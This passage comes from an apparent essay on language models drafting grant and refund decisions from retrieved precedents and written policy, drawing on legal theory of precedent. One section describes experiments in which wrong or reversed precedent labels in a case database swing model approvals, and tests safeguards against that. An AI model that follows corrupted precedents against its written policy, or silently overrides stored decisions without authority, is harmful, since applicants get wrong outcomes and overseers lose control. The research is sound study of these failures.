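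Evidence on how people treat such recommendations is mixed. Older research on people who supervise machines supports Gorer's warning that arbitrators may come to accept faulty drafts. At the child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, however, a technical fault caused the software to show call workers some incorrect risk scores, and De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova reported in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) that the workers were less likely to follow the software when its score was wrong. They had other information about each family, which probably helped. It is unclear how far this finding applies to drafted decisions. Unlike a score, a draft comes with reasons, so an officer who disagrees has to find the fault in them and write something better.

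The grants office could measure the effect on its own staff. A clerk would pick 800 applications and show the officers the software's draft for a randomly chosen half. If the officers' decisions matched the draft in 95% of the files where they saw it and 80% of the files where they did not, then seeing the draft would have changed the decision in about 15 of every 100 files. The 400 decisions made without a draft would also be the right ones to use for the next retraining.

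## Using past cases together with written rules

Training a model on past decisions stores them in its parameters, where nobody can look up or remove an individual case. An institution can instead keep its cases in a database and have a language model read a few of them, along with the written policy, each time it decides. If the institution later rejects a past decision, staff can exclude it from the search. Staff who doubt a draft decision can also see which cases the model read.

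In the invented grants office, one decision would go like this:

1. The software turns a new application into a short list of facts.
2. A search program finds the most similar past cases. It can count shared words, or it can convert each text into a list of numbers (an embedding) and pick the cases whose numbers are closest.
3. The software puts together a prompt containing an instruction to apply the written policy, the policy itself, the past cases with their recorded decisions, and the new application.
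4. The model answers "grant" or "refuse", with a sentence of reasons.

The policy should determine the answer, and the precedents (the past cases in the prompt) should help the model apply the policy as the office has before. But precedents can change the answer in ways the policy doesn't support.

### Changing only the recorded decisions

*Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) kept each new request the same and changed the precedents beside it. In one example, a customer asks the online games shop Steam to refund a game bought nine days earlier and played for three hours, because an update removed its advertised online co-op mode. Steam's policy, as the researchers paraphrase it, promises a refund within 14 days to anyone who has played for less than two hours. It leaves other requests to Steam's discretion, so this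 one could be approved or refused.

The three precedents were nearly identical to the request and included the same complaint. One customer wanted a refund for in-game currency, which the policy rules out. Another had a ban on the account, which forfeits the refund. The third had bought the game 200 days earlier and played it for 120 hours. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the main model in the study, decided the request six times in each condition.

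| Precedents in the prompt | Refunds approved |
|---|---|
| None | 1 of 6 |
| All three, marked DENY | 0 of 6 |
| The same three, marked APPROVE | 6 of 6 |
| The same three, with no decisions | 0 of 6 |

The full experiment used 65 requests under nine public policies, including Airbnb's refund rules, Apple's warranty and the US tax authority's rules on waiving penalties. One of the researchers wrote 310 candidate requests, and the team kept the borderline ones, which DeepSeek approved between 25% and 75% of the time in four trial decisions. Each request had three near-copies that qualified for approval under the policy and three that did not. The table gives the share of requests approved.

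| Precedents in the prompt | Marked DENY | No decisions shown | Marked APPROVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three that deserved approval | 5.6% | 33.1% | 44.1% |
| Three that deserved denial | 28.7% | 59.2% | 73.6% |

Changing DENY to APPROVE raised approval by 38.5 percentage points in the first row and 44.9 in the second, an average of 41.7. The facts worked in the opposite direction. When the prompt showed no decisions, approval was 26.2 points lower with precedents that deserved approval than with precedents that deserved denial. One possible reason is that a customer who has played for three hours looks worse beside three customers who played for less than two hours.

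When the recorded decisions are correct, these two effects partly cancel out. DeepSeek's approval rate was 44.1% with correctly approved precedents and 28.7% with correctly denied ones, a difference of only 15 points. An office that tested its system only with correct precedents could greatly underestimate how much precedents affect its decisions. Both rates are below the 55.1% DeepSeek approved without precedents, so correct precedents of either kind made it stricter.

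A second model, GPT-5.6 Luna, showed the same pattern on these requests, with effects of 32.7 and 21.0 points. On a separate set of invented policies, the recorded decisions also influenced Claude Haiku 5.5, with an effect of 30.9 points. Letting DeepSeek reason before answering reduced its effect from 55.1 to 37.5 points on those policies.

The figure of 41.7 points applies to close calls with near-identical precedents, not to a whole caseload. When Yao and colleagues replaced each request's near-identical precedents with those of a different request under the same policy, the effect of the recorded decisions fell from 42.7 points to 9.0, and the true effect after the swap could be zero. The effect of the facts fell only from 29.0 points to 22.3, a change that chance could explain. In another test with swapped precedents, the recorded decisions moved borderline requests by 11.5 points and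 a sample of other requests by 4.0. Precedents from an office's own files will usually be less alike than near-copies, but the study did not test cases retrieved from a real stream of requests.

The facts in good precedents might usefully correct the model by showing it what a weak request lacks. If so, they should mainly affect requests that people would deny. To test this, three people judged 40 of the requests from the written policy alone. They agreed to approve 19 and deny 20, and found too little information to decide one. Precedents that deserved approval lowered approval by 24.6 points on the requests people would approve and by 23.3 points on those they would deny. With only about 20 requests in each group, the true difference between these two effects could be as large as 25 points. Still, the precedents clearly moved some decisions away from the human answer.

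### Wrong decisions in the database

If recorded decisions have this much influence, a wrong one can lead to wrong decisions in new cases. To reduce this risk, Yao and colleagues had a model decide each retrieved case again from its facts, then showed the new decision instead of the stored one. They built a database of 468 cases under invented policies, reversed a quarter of the decisions at random, and used keyword search to find three precedents for each of 34 borderline requests. They aimed to cut the shift in decisions caused by the reversals by at least 70%. The four versions they tried cut it by an estimated 31–50%, but none of these estimates was precise enough to rule out no improvement.

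That measure also counted new errors made by the checking model. In an unplanned analysis, the researchers measured only how far decisions moved towards the reversed entries. Using the stored decisions unchanged caused a shift of 18.3 points, or 40.2 if the errors were in the cases the search ranked highest. Deciding the cases again brought both figures below 10. Hiding the stored decisions worked about as well against random errors, but less well against errors in the highest-ranked cases.

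For the grants office, this safeguard would replace past decisions with a model's reading of the policy. That is useful if a clerk has typed "grant" instead of "refuse" and the policy is clear. But the policy doesn't settle whether to pay for wheelchair ramps, so using a model to decide the office's forty ramp cases again would replace the officers' view with the model's.

### Evidence in favour of precedents

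In *Case Law Grounding*, Chen and Zhang (2023) found that past cases can be a better guide than written rules. In their method, a search finds 15 similar cases, a person or language model marks which ones apply, and those that apply automatically determine the decision. They tested the method on deciding whether to remove comments from three Reddit communities and on predicting how toxic two groups of people would find social media posts. The 95 human participants came from these communities and groups.

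In four of the five communities and groups, using precedents instead of written guidelines raised the accuracy of people's decisions by 16.0–23.3 percentage points and of language models' decisions by 20.8–32.9 points. In AmItheAsshole, a forum where users ask strangers to judge their personal disputes, the gains were 3.3 points for people and 10.6 for language models, small enough to be due to chance. Chen and Zhang suggest that this forum's moderators tolerate doubtful comments, so there was less ambiguity for precedents to resolve.

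The human participants also made their own decisions after looking at the precedents. In the four places where precedents had helped, these free decisions were not significantly better than decisions based on the guidelines. The improvement came only when the chosen precedents determined the answer. At AmItheAsshole, by contrast, the free decisions beat decisions based on the guidelines by 20 points.

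"Accurate" here means matching what the moderators or raters had decided, which is the standard they applied in practice. The precedents had an advantage because they came from the same records as the right answers, while the guidelines did not. The results are therefore better evidence of what a community does than of what it would endorse. The study also compared cases with rules instead of combining them, although Chen and Zhang expect the two to complement each other.

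### How much of a standard fits into words

If an office could write down its whole standard, it would need past cases only as examples. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, estimated how much people's judgments leave unwritten. They collected 317 million judgments on 2.8 million texts, such as which patents examiners granted, which papers conferences accepted and which jokes readers voted for. For each of 42 prediction tasks, they compared three kinds of model:

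- The "verifiable" model uses only checks that a program can carry out, such as whether new code passes its tests.
- The "articulable" model adds criteria written in words, such as "every inference warranted" for a mathematical proof, which a language model applies to each text.
- The full model also trains directly on the texts and judgments, so it can learn patterns that nobody has described.

The researchers scored each model by how often it ranked a preferred text above another, so guessing would score 0.5. On votes for short stories, the model with written criteria scored 0.665 and the full model 0.792. The written criteria therefore captured

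(0.665 − 0.5) / (0.792 − 0.5) = 57%

of what the full model could predict. Across whole fields, the share was at least 85% in coding, mathematics, journalism and law, and between 61% and 85% in humour, creative writing and peer review. It tended to be lower when more people took part in the judgment. Grants officers decide alone under a written policy, so they probably resemble patent examiners more than crowds of readers, and a good set of written criteria might capture most of what they do.

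Spangher and colleagues found that more criteria, better wording or stronger models would not close the gap. They don't call what remains tacit knowledge (things people know but can't state), but the result fits Gong and colleagues' finding that direct training worked better than written reasoning. An institution should ask whether it wants a model to learn the unwritten part of its decisions, because a model that predicts refusals better than any written criteria may have learned to recognise inflated estimates or surnames.

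Longer rules don't necessarily make people agree. Spangher and colleagues cite research on food-safety inspectors who applied the same written code to identical conditions and disagreed 60% of the time. Having inspectors review one another's work reduced the disagreement, but adding more rules did not.

### What one past decision commits an office to

A prompt with three precedents in it doesn't tell the model how much each one should count. Legal theorists have a more exact account of what a past decision requires. The philosopher John Horty's reason model, set out in *Constraint and Freedom in the Common Law*, treats courts as gradually building a shared ranking of reasons. Mullins (2026), in *Distinguishing and Reinterpreting in the Reason Model of Precedent*, gives the definitions:

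- A factor is a relevant fact that favours one side.
- A case consists of its factors, its outcome and the reason the court gave, which is one or more of the factors favouring that outcome.
- Each decision ranks the court's reason above all the opposing factors in that case, separately and together.
- A new decision is permissible if it doesn't contradict the ranking so far. An outcome is required if no decision the other way would be permissible.

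Suppose the grants office once gave money to an owner with high need and tax arrears, and the officer cited the need as the reason. That decision ranked need above arrears. If another owner applies with only those two factors, the office must give the grant, because an officer could refuse only by citing the arrears, which would rank arrears above need and contradict the first decision.

Suppose a third owner has high need and arrears, and has also made a false statement on the form. The officer still can't refuse because of the arrears, but may refuse because of the false statement, which the first case did not involve. Lawyers call this distinguishing the precedent. The officer may instead make the grant, since nothing yet ranks false statements above need.

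The officer's decision will bind the office in later cases, and the reason she records can matter as much as the decision itself. If she refuses because of the false statement, the ranking from weakest to strongest becomes arrears, need, false statement. The office must then refuse a needy owner who makes a false statement, even if the owner has no arrears. If she cites the false statement and the arrears together, the office remains free to help that owner.

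A related theory, the result model, ignores the stated reasons and requires the same outcome only if the new case is at least as strong as the old one. Suppose the first owner was also over 70, though the officer mentioned only need. A younger owner with the same need and arrears has a weaker case, so the result model would allow a refusal, while the reason model would not. Mullins points out that courts sometimes avoid following a precedent by reinterpreting it, which here would mean claiming that the first owner's age had been essential. If courts could always do this, the reason model would become equivalent to the result model. Mullins therefore treats such reinterpretation as a limited form of overruling, which needs its own justification.

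The reason model also assumes that past decisions are consistent, and real records often aren't. In the simplified grants record, officers approved 50 applications with high need and arrears and refused 50 others like them. If the officers cited need when approving and arrears when refusing, each reason outranks the other. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) gives a similar example, in which two conflicting precedents require opposite outcomes in a third case. Someone would have to settle which decisions stand before anyone could use this part of the record to decide new cases.

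These theories make the Steam result look less foolish. If Steam had refunded a customer with the same complaint and a banned account, a customer without a ban would have a stronger claim, and consistency would require a refund. Similarly, the approval rate in the main experiment was lowest, at 5.6%, when stronger requests were marked DENY. The model may have treated the marked decisions as valid precedents. But the written policy says that a banned account gets no refund, so the precedent was a mistake, and the model was instructed to apply the policy. This reasoning also cannot explain the effect of facts shown without decisions, since a case without a decision sets no precedent.

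### Fit and justification

A ranking of need and arrears is little help with questions that neither factor covers, such as what counts as an essential repair. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued that judges should look for the principles behind past decisions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretivist Theories of Law* calls this view interpretivism. Under interpretivism, people's legal rights depend on the principles that best justify a community's political practices. An interpretation must both fit the past decisions reasonably well and justify them by showing how they serve something worthwhile.

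Suppose the grants officers approved 30 of their forty ramps, and someone proposes three principles to explain the decisions.

| A ramp is an essential repair if | Decisions it fits, out of 40 |
|---|---|
| the house would decay without it | 10 |
| the owner could not go on living there without it | 36 |
| the owner has lived in the city for over twenty years | 37 |

The first principle would rule out every ramp, so it fails the test of fit. The third fits best, and if the files recorded length of residence, a model trained only to predict decisions would learn it. But the third principle gives no good reason to pay for a ramp. Dworkin's judge would choose the second and treat the four decisions that don't fit as mistakes.

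Fit also stops judges from imposing their own ideals. According to The New Republic's *Virtues and Verdicts*, Dworkin believed that equal citizenship requires a decent minimum of housing, nutrition and medical care, but that American courts could not insist on it because it did not fit the constitutional system. A language model interpreting the grants record should be under the same restriction. It should not present free repairs for all as a principle behind fifteen years of means-tested grants, even if that principle is attractive.

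The main difficulty arises when the record itself is unjust. Dyzenhaus (2022), in *Dworkin and Unjust Law*, recalls a South African law professor who accepted Dworkin's theory and in 1984 urged the country's liberal judges to resign. The professor argued that the best theory of the law under apartheid was white supremacist, and that judges had a legal duty to apply it. Critics used the same example against Dworkin. Dyzenhaus argues that Dworkin's reply left him caught between saying that very unjust laws are invalid and saying that they are valid despite their injustice.

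A grants office faces a milder form of this problem if its officers have consistently treated one group worse. A principle that closely fits their decisions will include the discrimination, and a principle that leaves it out may fit too few of the decisions to count as an interpretation of them. The council would do better to reject the decisions openly than to look for a principle that excuses them.

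### Who may declare a past decision mistaken

A court overrules a precedent when it rejects it outright. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* explains that a lower court in a common-law system must follow a higher court's precedent even if it thinks the decision was wrong. It may distinguish the precedent, which means declining to follow it because the new case is different in some way. Appeal courts can often overrule their own decisions, but they usually need a stronger reason than disagreement, such as that the decision was plainly wrong.

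Following a past decision that was wrong needs a justification. One is that similar people should get similar treatment, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that this doesn't justify repeating an error. Another is that people may have planned around earlier decisions, and they benefit from being able to predict later ones. *What About the Precedent* (2021) describes overruling as rare because it threatens the stability of the legal system. It suggests that judges who disagree with a precedent find it easier to say that the facts of the new case are different than to overrule it.

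The grants office could divide these powers similarly. Officers could distinguish past cases, and an appeals panel could overrule individual decisions that broke the written policy. Only the council could change the policy. Software should have no more authority than an officer. It could point out a difference between two cases or report that a precedent seems to contradict the policy, but a person with the right authority should decide what to do. The safeguard that Yao and colleagues tested gives software much more power, because it sets aside stored decisions without telling anyone or giving a reason.

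The half grants for owners just over the income limit show why authority matters. The officers have made so many of these grants that a language model would easily find three to support another. But the council set the limit, and the officers had no power to change it, however often they departed from it. The engineers should not decide by adjusting a prompt whether the precedents or the policy should count for more. If the precedents do, the software will keep paying half grants that the council never approved, and if the policy does, it will end a long-standing practice that the council might have wanted to keep.

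The council could review a list of the half grants and either write the ten per cent margin into the policy or overrule the practice. If it overrules the practice, a clerk should mark the half grants as overruled, with the date and the council's reason, and exclude them from future searches. Deleting them would erase the record of the practice. Any model already trained on them would need retraining.

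The council would also have to decide what happens to people who already have an answer. When a court overrules a precedent, the new view normally applies to the past too. Applying this strictly could mean asking the widow to return the $4,500 she has already spent on her roof, so the council would probably limit the change to new applications. If it found that the office had wrongly refused people, it could write to them and invite them to apply again.
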